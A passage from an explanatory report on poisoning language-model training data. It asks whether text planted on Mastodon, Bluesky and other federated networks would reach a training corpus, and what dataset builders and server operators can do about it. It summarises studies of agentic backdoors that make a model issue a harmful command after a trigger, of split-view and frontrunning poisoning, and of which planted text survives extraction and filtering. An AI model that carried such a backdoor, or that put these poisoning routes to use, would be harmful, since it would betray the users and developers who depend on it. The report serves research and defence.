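### A harder test in 2026

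Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex and more dangerous behaviour. They trained models to work as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They planted text meant to make an agent issue a harmful command after a trigger. This text appeared only in pretraining, and the models then went through three stages of clean post-training.

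With 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts. On a single attempt, it issued the command 50.9 percent of the time on average. With a different trigger, these rates were much lower, at 10.5 and 1.8 percent respectively. Clean models never issued the command. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, even though all the models had the same corpus. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences.

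With 250 documents, the success rate after post-training was zero in all five runs across three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, it was between 0 and 1.4 percent.

Comparing by number of documents exaggerates the difference from the gibberish result, because these documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them contained roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount that Souly and colleagues used. The fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which had almost no effect here even though a similar amount of text reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study.

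These experiments also suggest that a constant number of poisoned documents may not be enough for complex behaviours. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the same trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Each model had a corpus suited to its size, so the poisoned share differed too. Each result came from a single run, and chance has a large effect at this scale. When the researchers trained the largest model three times with 0.1 percent of the corpus poisoned, the success rate for that trigger ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. It would take many more runs to separate the effects of count, share and chance.

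### When the share does matter

Some planted text is meant to make a model worse at everything, as in the protests against crawlers that ignore robots.txt. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They compared the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on ordinary text and found that the relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

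Δ ≈ *C* · ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the corpus, and *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. If the amount of planted text stays the same while the corpus grows, both the share and the damage shrink.

Standard theory predicts that *a* is 2. A well-trained model is near the lowest error it can reach, so a small shift in its weights raises the error by roughly the square of the shift. If the shift is proportional to the poisoned share, the damage grows with the square of that share. Halder and colleagues instead found exponents that were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language. The experiments used larger poisoned shares than the backdoor studies, so the formula may not hold for very small ones.

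This law is compatible with the result of Souly and colleagues, because a backdoor can work every time its trigger appears while barely changing the model's average performance on ordinary text.

### Larger models

The 13-billion-weight model in Souly and colleagues' study is still the largest in any of these pretraining experiments. The 2026 studies, including those with contrary results, used smaller models. Leading companies train on trillions of tokens, many times more than the 260 billion in the largest test. The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant as the corpus grew about 40-fold, which is a good reason to take the pattern seriously, but nobody has shown publicly that it continues at commercial scale.

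Anthropic argues that the exact amount of planted text needed matters less to attackers than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any particular text into a company's training data.

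## Would text planted on these networks reach a training corpus?

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the planted text into the corpus themselves. A real post would reach a corpus only if it stayed online until someone copied it, the copy included its text, and the text passed the corpus builder's filters. Two studies have examined how outsiders' text could get into training data, but neither covered Mastodon, Bluesky or any other federated network.

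### When a dataset differs from what its makers saw

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could change a training dataset. Most earlier research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could, and studied the effects. The paper identifies two ways to do it, which it calls split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning.

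Split-view poisoning affects datasets that are only lists of web addresses, as many image datasets are. The makers publish each image's address and caption, and users download the images themselves, perhaps years later. By then an address may supply something different from what the makers saw. Its domain may also have a new owner, because anyone can register an expired domain. The researchers calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

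Content at old addresses often changes for harmless reasons. The researchers compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with the files at the same addresses in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of the files were identical to the originals. Someone may have resized an image or saved it in another format.

Frontrunning poisoning affects snapshots of websites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they undo a bad edit keeps it permanently. From Wikipedia's public edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that bad edits to 6.5 percent of English articles could have ended up in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they thought rates this high were unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits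 how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had already used expired domains this way, and found none. One suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The conference's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only if a dataset lacks standard integrity checks. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked them. Both points seem right, since the checks were easy to add but hardly anyone had added them.

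Text corpora such as C4 and Dolma contain the text itself, so people who download them do not have to visit the original pages. Split-view poisoning is therefore mainly a problem for datasets distributed as lists of addresses. But these lists have an advantage for authors, because anyone who tries to download content after its author has deleted it gets nothing.

The snapshot problem applies to text corpora, as when the crawler saved Ana's wrong closing time for the library. But the Wikipedia estimates don't apply to federated networks, because any reader can undo a bad edit on Wikipedia, while only the author or someone running a service can remove a post on Mastodon or Bluesky. No published study appears to have compared how long planted posts stay up on these networks with how often crawlers visit.

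### Following a comment through the pipeline

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the Dolma corpus. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues published a study of a much larger part of the web, the pages where readers can leave comments. They split the chance that a planted comment reaches a corpus into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

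The second probability counts only pages with comments, and the third counts only comments that the software has extracted.

The researchers used pages that Common Crawl saved in December 2025. They replaced comments in their own copies of these pages with planted ones, then processed the pages as a corpus builder would. They did not post anything on live websites.

| Stage | What they measured | Result |
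|---|---|---|
| Finding comments | Share of 181,857 crawled pages with comments | 3.4% |
| Extraction | Share of simulated comments still present in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| Filtering | Share of those that passed Dolma 3's filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 percent. The paper's introduction says 0.15 percent and does not explain the difference.

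Filtering removed far more comments than extraction did. Simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, kept 28.8 percent of the pages. A filter for English text kept 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of what was left. Removing duplicates made no further difference.

These filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment under a long article will usually pass or fail with the article. None of them checks for manipulation. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

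### What the 0.13 percent means

The 0.13 percent figure is the chance that a page picked at random from the crawl has comments and would carry a planted one into the corpus. It is not the share of any corpus that is planted text. The researchers point out that the figure is higher than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but planted comments could affect that many pages only if someone posted on every page that had comments.

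They also compare their result with the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish. That comparison is weak because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 comments would contain much less text than 250 documents.

Gibberish may also disappear before training, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text, only 1.2 percent of the gibberish survived, compared with 65.3 percent of claims that one brand was better than another. The 250-document result is therefore a poor guide to corpora built from rewritten pages.

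The first number in the calculation, 3.4 percent, is probably too high. It counts pages that show comments, but some of these sites may no longer accept them, and others may block automated posting in ways that don't show in a saved page. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The other two numbers depend on the software and filters tested, and AI companies may use different ones.

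The researchers applied the same method to online advertising and found that advertisements were not a realistic route into a corpus. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text advertisements. A visitor's browser fills these slots by running scripts, but Common Crawl saves the page without running them. They then loaded 10,000 pages with scripts running and still found no readable text written by an advertiser. Text that people see on a page can therefore fail to reach a corpus, which matters for Mastodon because it also relies on scripts to display posts.

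### The effect on the models

In a separate experiment, Graf and colleagues trained models on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with small amounts of planted text that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. They used the same kind of probability test as Zhang and colleagues, comparing each sentence with a version that swapped the names. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained without the planted text preferred the favoured name 52.5 percent of the time, close to chance.

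The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that preference in the smallest and largest models. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, used no planted text.

| Planted share of tokens | 65 million weights | The same, after instruction tuning | 1.3 billion weights | The same, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
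| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Planted text shifted the larger model's preference by 11 to 19 points, but only 2 to 3 points remained after instruction tuning. Planting a hundred times as much text barely changed what remained. Each score came from 20 test comparisons per pair of names, so chance could explain part of a difference that small.

The larger model started with at least as strong a preference as the smaller one but lost more of it during tuning. If that pattern continued at larger sizes, the effect on a commercial chatbot would be very small. This is far from certain, because the largest model tested is tiny by commercial standards and the experiment covered only three pairs of names.

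The study did not train a model on the comments that survived the filters. Its percentages also cannot be compared directly. The 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while the model experiments varied the share of training tokens, and a comment is usually only a small part of a page.

### WordPress is not Mastodon

The comments the researchers studied were mostly on blogs. According to the appendix, 85.2 percent of the pages with comments used WordPress, a program for running blogs and other websites. The appendix lists nine named platforms, none of which is a federated network, and a category for generic forms. The closest to Lemmy are two older forum programs, phpBB and vBulletin, which together account for less than 1 percent of the pages.

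Even the 85.2 percent figure needs some caution. The appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, about twice the total the main text gives for all pages scanned. The two figures must come from different counts, and the paper does not explain how they relate.

The more important difference is where the text appears. A blog comment sits below someone else's article, which helps the page get through the filters. A Mastodon post usually has its own page, with at most a few replies. The results for comments therefore can't be transferred to federated posts.

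### Does a crawler reach the post?

Planted text must be published before a crawler can find it, and some servers are trying to keep automated accounts out. Szell (2026) wrote in August that attempted sign-ups by AI bots on the Mastodon server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000 percent within weeks. The server added a rule that only humans may join, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it. Szell does not report how many got in or suggest that the bots were meant to influence training data.

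The crawler must then visit the server, which may depend on the server's robots.txt file. Mastodon's 2023 change to its default file disallowed OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's. GoToSocial's default file disallows many more AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's. Under default settings, a post on a GoToSocial server is therefore less likely than one on a Mastodon server to get into a corpus built from Common Crawl.

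GoToSocial's documentation advises administrators to block connections from crawlers that ignore the file. This method, which *Somesite I Used To Crawl* calls active blocking, works only if the server recognises the crawler.

Individual pages can also carry the tags "noindex", which asks search engines not to list the page, and "noarchive", which asks them not to keep a copy. The page for a November 2026 post had both (Macgregor, 2026). Microsoft will honour "noarchive" only until March 2027, and other AI companies may ignore both tags when they collect training data.

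No published count shows how many federated servers refuse each crawler, or what share of their public posts any crawler has saved.

### Does the saved page contain the post?

A crawler can save a Mastodon page without saving any readable post. The blog post *Mastodon and HTML* (2022) reports that pages from Mastodon 3.5.3 were readable in a simple browser that did not run JavaScript, but a test release of version 4.0 showed only a request to enable it.

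Mastodon pages still worked this way in 2026. When the page for Szell's post loaded without scripts, its main part contained only a logo and a request to enable JavaScript or use an app. The full text was in the page's metadata, the hidden descriptions that other websites use to create link previews. Software that extracts only the visible part of the page would save the request instead of the post.

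*The rise of the AI crawler*, by the web hosting company Vercel, reports that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, ByteDance, Perplexity and Common Crawl did not run scripts, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's downloaded some script files. Google's and Apple's crawlers did run scripts, so they could load a Mastodon page much as a person's browser would. The companies may have changed their crawlers since those tests.

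This makes it harder to interpret the leaked list of sites that Meta allegedly scraped. Even if the list is genuine and Meta's crawler visited the 46 addresses that mention Mastodon, it may have collected little text from their ordinary pages. It could still have read the metadata or obtained posts another way.

A count of fediverse pages in Common Crawl could mislead for the same reason. Thousands of saved Mastodon pages might all contain the same request to enable JavaScript. Crawls from before Mastodon 4.0 may hold more readable posts per page than later ones, though each server changed only when its administrator upgraded it.

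Mastodon also offers each user's main posts as an RSS feed, a file that news-reading programs use to check for updates. *Mastodon and HTML* recommends the feed as a way to read posts without scripts. A crawler could read the feeds too, but it is unclear how often crawlers save them or whether corpus builders keep them.

Other fediverse programs, such as GoToSocial, put posts directly in the page. GoToSocial version 0.20 lets people hide some posts from visitors who aren't logged in. GoToSocial sends this preference to other servers, which can hide their copies too if they support it. What a crawler gets therefore depends on the server's software and the author's settings.

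No published study appears to have run a large sample of saved Mastodon, Lemmy or Bluesky pages through the extraction software that corpus builders use. Federated posts therefore have no figure comparable to the 71.9 percent that Graf and colleagues found for comments.

### Do the filters keep something so short?

Mastodon posts can normally be up to 500 characters, though servers may set a different limit, according to *A Herd of Young Mastodonts* (2024). Five hundred characters is about 125 tokens, compared with about 75 for the longest Bluesky post. A page with a single post may therefore fall below a filter's minimum length.

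The simulated comments were even shorter, but they appeared below articles. A thread with many replies could similarly surround a short post with more text. On Lemmy, where discussions are longer, a page may contain plenty of text even if each comment is brief.

Posts could also be filtered out for their language or quality, not just their length. Dolma 3's English filter would remove most posts in other languages, while a multilingual corpus might keep them. The quality classifier in the comment study scored whole pages, so its results don't show how it would score a page containing only one person's post.

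No one appears to have published the share of federated posts that pass a training corpus's filters. Chou and colleagues kept a small share of Bluesky posts, but that figure is not a substitute because they removed replies and posts with links, which a corpus builder might want to keep.

### Copies on other servers

Federation gives a crawler more than one chance to find a post. In February 2026, Mastodon's software team posted a link to its monthly development update (Mastodon, 2026). Elektrine, a different website, displayed a copy of the post as ordinary text, with the author's handle and a link to the original, and showed the same copy at a second address. A crawler that could not read the original page might therefore have collected the text from either Elektrine page.

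Mastodon servers don't normally show such copies to the public. According to Mastodon's *Changelog* (2024), logged-out visitors who open a local link to a post from another server see a page asking them to confirm before going to the original. Earlier versions redirected them automatically. A crawler could therefore collect the copy of Ana's deleted post on Carla's server if that server displayed it publicly, as Elektrine does, but probably not if it ran Mastodon.

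The effect of removing duplicates on these copies is hard to predict, because the same post may appear with different menus, replies or counts on different servers. If extraction removes most of that surrounding text, the builder can easily recognise the copies and keep only one, but otherwise they may look like separate documents. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed no additional comments, but their comments were on different pages with different articles, so the finding doesn't show what would happen to copies of the same post.

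Mastodon 4.2.0, released in September 2023, added canonical links, which identify a page's preferred address. A corpus builder could use them to group copies of a post, but only if the server hosting a copy includes the link and the builder's software reads it. It is unclear how many fediverse pages meet both conditions, or how many copies of a typical post appear in any large corpus.

### Why there is no overall figure

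The separate findings can't be combined into an estimate for federated posts, because each probability in Graf and colleagues' formula depends on the stage before it. If extraction keeps only the pages with long threads, for example, the filters will pass a larger share of those pages than of Mastodon pages in general. Replacing one number with a guess about Mastodon and keeping the others would produce a figure that looks precise but has no evidence behind it.

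Researchers could measure these stages without planting anything by sampling ordinary public posts, looking for the pages in Common Crawl, and running any saved copies through open extraction and filtering software. This would probably be informative, because in the comment study, pages with ordinary comments passed the filters at a similar rate to pages with planted ones. The results would apply only to the crawl and filters tested.

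Even a complete study of web pages would miss posts that collectors obtain through the networks' own protocols. Those posts skip the extraction stage, but collectors still have to decide whether to use them for training and which filters to apply.

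## What can dataset builders, servers and protocol designers do?

Dataset builders decide which collected posts a model will learn from, so they can remove planted text and posts that have been deleted, even after a crawler has saved them. Server administrators have to act earlier, by limiting who can post and who can copy posts. Protocol designers can keep some posts off the public network from the start. Researchers have tested few of these measures on federated networks, and some of the measures work against each other.

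### Hashes and slower snapshots

Some datasets are only lists of addresses, and the files at those addresses can change. Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each file alongside its address. Anyone who downloads the file later computes its hash and discards the file if the two hashes differ. This check catches every swapped file, because even a tiny change produces a different hash, but it doesn't catch files that were already bad when the makers first saw them.

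The researchers contacted the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six now publish hashes. But hashes only help if the downloading software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found only one script that used them among the most popular download scripts for each. They therefore added an optional check to img2dataset, a tool that made 75 percent of the download requests they observed.

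This check can discard much of a dataset. In the 2018 dataset of captioned images, it would have rejected 62 percent of the images still online. A looser hash would accept resized images, but Carlini and colleagues concluded that it would not meaningfully prevent attacks.

For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, they proposed giving moderators more time. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that nobody could predict when a particular article's turn would come. If moderators take Δ hours on average to undo vandalism and the snapshot takes *T* hours, the share of articles protected is roughly

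1 − Δ / *T*

If Δ is 2.5 hours and *T* is 24 hours, that is about 90 percent. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The researchers estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 percent. Both figures were calculated from Wikipedia's edit history, not measured in tests, and the protection is weaker where moderators are slow.

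Waiting before adding posts from a federated network to a dataset keeps out planted posts only if someone takes them down in the meantime. Some administrators refused to remove the pro-Russian accounts that IFTAS reported, so waiting would not have kept out those accounts' posts.

Web crawls are harder to protect. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor who can detect malicious changes. A builder could trust something only if it appears on many different websites. This would be a poor test on the fediverse, where one person's post may appear on hundreds of servers because people there follow the author. A builder would have to count authors instead, but one person can run many accounts.

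### Filtering by where text came from

Graf and colleagues suggested several changes to the processing of web pages but did not test them. Extraction software could recognise user comments and either remove them or filter them separately, for example by quality or date. A planted comment would then no longer pass just because it sat below a good article. Removing comments would also discard a lot of genuine discussion. A Mastodon page contains only user posts, so a rule that removed all such text would remove the whole network. Separate filters would have little text to assess in posts of a sentence or two.

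Builders could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Mastodon and Bluesky would pass this test because everyone who posts there has an account, even if nobody reviewed the application. A stricter rule could consider whether a server has open registration and active moderators, but it would also penalise honest people whose administrator has lost interest.

Builders can also use moderators' decisions as evidence about a post, but they can't see all of them. When a Bluesky host suspends an account, the network broadcasts the change, and most labels are public. According to Newbold, the network does not broadcast an AppView's own takedowns or a relay's decision to stop connecting to a host. Someone who collects posts directly from the repositories may therefore keep material that Bluesky's moderators have hidden from its users.

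The last suggestion is to compare successive crawls of a page and treat the page as riskier if new user content has appeared. That could work for an old blog post that suddenly attracts comments. On a social network, where new posts are normal, it would flag almost every active profile and thread.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that harmful training data can pass content screening, which is another weakness of filters that look only at the text.

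Builders also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. Carlini and colleagues favour a public record of every item's address, description and hash, so that users can confirm they all received the same dataset. Graf and colleagues warn that publishing sources and filters might help an attacker, though they don't know by how much. Secrecy definitely harms people whose posts are collected, because they can't ask a builder to remove the posts without knowing who has them.

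### Checking the network again before training

A builder can apply deletions by comparing the dataset with the network just before training. On the AT Protocol, this requires a table listing each post's author DID, its location and the hash of the saved version. The builder downloads each author's current repository and, following atproto's specification, treats missing posts as deleted and posts with a different hash as edited. The builder can check the account's status and any AI preference stored in the repository at the same time.

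The work seems manageable. Chou and colleagues gathered the posts of about 25 million accounts in thirteen days. A builder who follows the firehose continuously needs to download only the repositories where something went wrong, and does not need a full copy of every account's hash tree, which would be impractical to maintain. AT Protocol (2026) describes Tap, a free tool released in December 2025 that helps developers follow the firehose reliably and fetch older posts.

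Many builders checking at once could overload a small host, so atproto's specification recommends asking the relay for a copy first. Public mirrors could also spread the load. *AT Protocol Developers* lists one called Hubble, which received a grant from Bluesky in March 2026 and is meant to copy all the network's public data. A check against a mirror will miss any deletions the mirror hasn't applied.

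To find deleted posts on the fediverse, a builder would have to request every post again from its original server. A tombstone shows that the post was deleted, but if the server has closed or blocked the builder's crawler, the builder can't tell whether it was. If the builder treats every failed request as a deletion, the dataset loses everything from servers that have shut down. Otherwise, it keeps any posts that their authors deleted before the server closed.

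This final check catches more deletions if dataset builders wait before running it. If Bluesky users delete posts as quickly as the people Minaei and colleagues surveyed, a check one week after each post would catch about 65 percent of the posts that users eventually delete. Waiting makes the dataset slightly older, which hardly matters for a model that takes months to develop.

*Apertus* has shown that a developer can apply new refusals to old crawls. No builder of a large text corpus appears to have published a similar check for deleted social media posts.

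### An honest correction looks like tampering

Suppose a builder publishes a list of post addresses with a hash of each post's text. The list includes Ana's post about the library, and she corrects the closing time the day after the hashes are computed. Anyone who downloads the post after her edit gets text that doesn't match the hash, so the software rejects her correction just as it would reject a stranger's tampering. If the builder distributes the text itself, the result is worse, because the hash guarantees that everyone receives the wrong closing time.

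Signatures solve part of this problem on the AT Protocol. The builder could accept any version that has a valid signature from Ana's repository, which would let her corrections through and keep a stranger's changes out. But if someone hijacked her account and planted text, the builder would accept that too, whereas checking the hash would have revealed the change.

A builder could accept signed edits but run the new text through every filter again. This takes more computing time and works only as well as the filters do. It would also help little on the fediverse, where most posts probably have no lasting signature.

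### Comparing versions means keeping them

A builder needs the earlier version to notice a suspicious change between two crawls, but that version may be the text the author wanted to remove. A collection of before-and-after pairs would preserve people's mistakes and regrets in an easily searchable form. If the text is personal data, European erasure rights can apply even if the builder never uses it for training.

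Storing only a hash of a post's old version avoids keeping the text, but the hash shows only that something changed. It also isn't perfectly private, because someone who guesses the wording of a short post can confirm the guess by hashing it.

MinHash, the method for finding near-copies, might seem like a good compromise because the builder would not have to keep the text. But it works badly on short posts. "The town library closes at five on Saturdays" contains four sequences of five words. Changing "five" to "six" alters three of them, so the two versions share one sequence out of seven distinct ones, and the score is

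J = 1/7 ≈ 0.14

A one-word correction looks like an almost complete rewrite.

The builder could instead keep old versions for a fixed period, compare them and then delete them. This would miss slower changes but limit how long deleted text survives. The right period depends on how quickly planted posts change, which nobody appears to have measured on these networks.

### Sign-up checks and rate limits

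Graf and colleagues suggest that websites require accounts, limit how often people can post, and flag repetitive comments. These measures would reduce the number of pages where someone can plant text. Federated networks already require accounts, so how much protection this gives them depends on how easily someone can get one.

The best evidence for sign-up checks is that the spammers of February 2024 chose servers without them. No study appears to have measured the effect of Mastodon's later decision to close registration by default. Sign-up checks do not protect against hijacked accounts, such as those used in the April 2026 campaign on Bluesky.

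A limit on posting slows an account that sends spam, and atproto's specification also lets services slow a whole host that sends too much. A limit on downloads mainly protects a server from overload, because a patient collector can still copy everything. Even at the considerate pace that Damie and Cyffers chose, a crawler could make up to 216,000 requests a day to one server.

### Signed requests and crawler blocking

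A Mastodon server normally gives a public post to any program that requests it in ActivityPub's format. In an optional "secure mode", the server requires other servers to sign these requests, so it can refuse servers it has blocked. Secure mode does not cover ordinary web pages, and it can't identify an unwelcome collector who sets up a new server. In this mode, Mastodon also stops attaching its older type of lasting signature to posts, because such signatures let others pass posts along without contacting the author's server. Secure mode therefore gives the administrator some control over copying, but readers of a forwarded copy lose evidence of who wrote it.

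Administrators can also try to keep crawlers off their web pages. After Meta's alleged scraping list leaked, fediverse developers suggested in *Defenses against scraping, from Meta and others?* that fediverse software could come with a stricter robots.txt file, offer during installation to block known crawlers' network addresses, or work with Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser do a small calculation before it shows a page. One reader barely notices the calculation, but the computation adds up for a crawler that requests millions of pages. No published study appears to have measured how well Anubis works on fediverse servers.

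These measures affect more than AI companies:

| Measure | Small servers | Researchers | Archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing sign-ups | Volunteers have to read applications, and newcomers may give up | Little effect on reading public posts | Little effect |
| Limiting downloads | Less risk of overload | Slower collection | Slower collection, so more posts disappear first |
| Requiring signed requests | More computing work and problems with some other software | They need to run a server or use web pages | The same |
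| Blocking crawlers | Less traffic, but a list to maintain | Less fediverse text in open crawls | Gaps in the public record unless the administrator makes exceptions |

Blocking can also change which posts remain available to crawlers. If well-run servers refuse crawlers and abandoned ones don't, the fediverse text in a crawl will come increasingly from abandoned servers, which spammers have favoured. This is plausible but untested. Blocking Common Crawl makes it harder for outsiders to find out how much fediverse text gets into training data, and it may not affect companies with their own crawlers.

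AI companies may be able to do without this text. A workshop report published by the IETF noted that opt-out controls were spreading and reducing the data available for AI. This worried some participants, but at least one AI vendor said that "there are plenty of tokens available" for training even if many people opted out.

### Non-public posts on the AT Protocol

A participant in the fediverse discussion argued that non-public posts resist scraping much better than public ones, both technically and legally. Until recently the AT Protocol had no such posts, because everything in an account's repository was public. In March 2026, its developers announced plans for "permissioned data", non-public data with explicit rules about who can see it. They published a full proposal in July and a first test version on 20 August, by which time they had renamed the feature "spaces".

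AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live* (2026) compares a space to a miniature network with a gate. One account, the space authority, decides which other accounts may enter. Members' posts stay on their own PDSes, in repositories separate from their public ones. Spaces have no relay, so the posts do not appear on the firehose, and apps with permission fetch them directly from each member's PDS.

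This closes the easiest route for collecting posts in bulk but does not make them secret. In AT Protocol's words, spaces provide "access control not confidentiality". The posts are not encrypted, and any person or app admitted to a space can read everything in it, so one member could copy all of it. The risk grows with the number of members, and Holmgren (2026) wrote in *Reintroducing Spaces* that the design had to work for forums with 100,000 users. If a forum that size admits anyone who asks, its posts are not much more private than public ones.

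Spaces also create problems for people outside them. Researchers, archives and volunteers who track propaganda can't study a closed group without permission. Relays don't carry posts made in a space, so they can't cut off spam there. But text planted in a space wouldn't reach a collector through the firehose.

In *Permissioned Data Spaces Protocol Timeline*, Newbold (2026) expected permissioned data spaces to become generally available in November. They entered public beta on 1 December, when AT Protocol's *The Spaces Public Beta is Now Live* reported that more than 1,300 hosts had enabled them within 24 hours. These hosts include Bluesky's own, so nearly every account on the network can now use spaces through an app that supports them.

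Most Bluesky conversations will stay public for now. Newbold (2026) wrote in *Atproto spaces alpha updates* on 21 November that the Bluesky app would not introduce a group or community feature in December.

### The IETF working group

The IETF is working to make the public side of the protocol a formal standard, and approved the charter of its Authenticated Transfer working group on 19 March 2026. The charter covers the signed repositories, the method of synchronising copies, the format of addresses, and the requirements for account identifiers. One of the group's key goals is for synchronisation to include notice of deletions.

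Bluesky's protocol already sends such notices. The immediate benefit of standardizing the protocol would be that independent developers would have a stable document to follow, and a dataset builder could write one program to apply deletions from every host that followed it. The standard could not make anyone delete a copy. It would make copying easier, because the goals in the IETF charter include letting small participants see the whole network and supporting redistribution through several layers of intermediaries.

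The group's charter excludes non-public data, so it doesn't cover Spaces. It also excludes the formats of particular applications, so it probably doesn't cover a record of someone's AI preferences.

Progress has been slow. In July, Newbold's *Current Doc Status* presented drafts on repositories and synchronisation that described the protocol as it already worked, so that the group could discuss changes afterwards. Nobody had started the document on account identifiers. In September the IETF listed only those two drafts, both written by individuals, and in October adopting a first draft was still a future milestone for the group. Discussion at the group's November meeting gave Bluesky's developers enough confidence to settle the address format for spaces, even though spaces are outside the group's scope.

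The drafts also leave open how the standard will deal with privacy. In July, Newbold thought the synchronisation document was probably the best place to discuss it, but asked whether privacy should have its own section or go in the security section.
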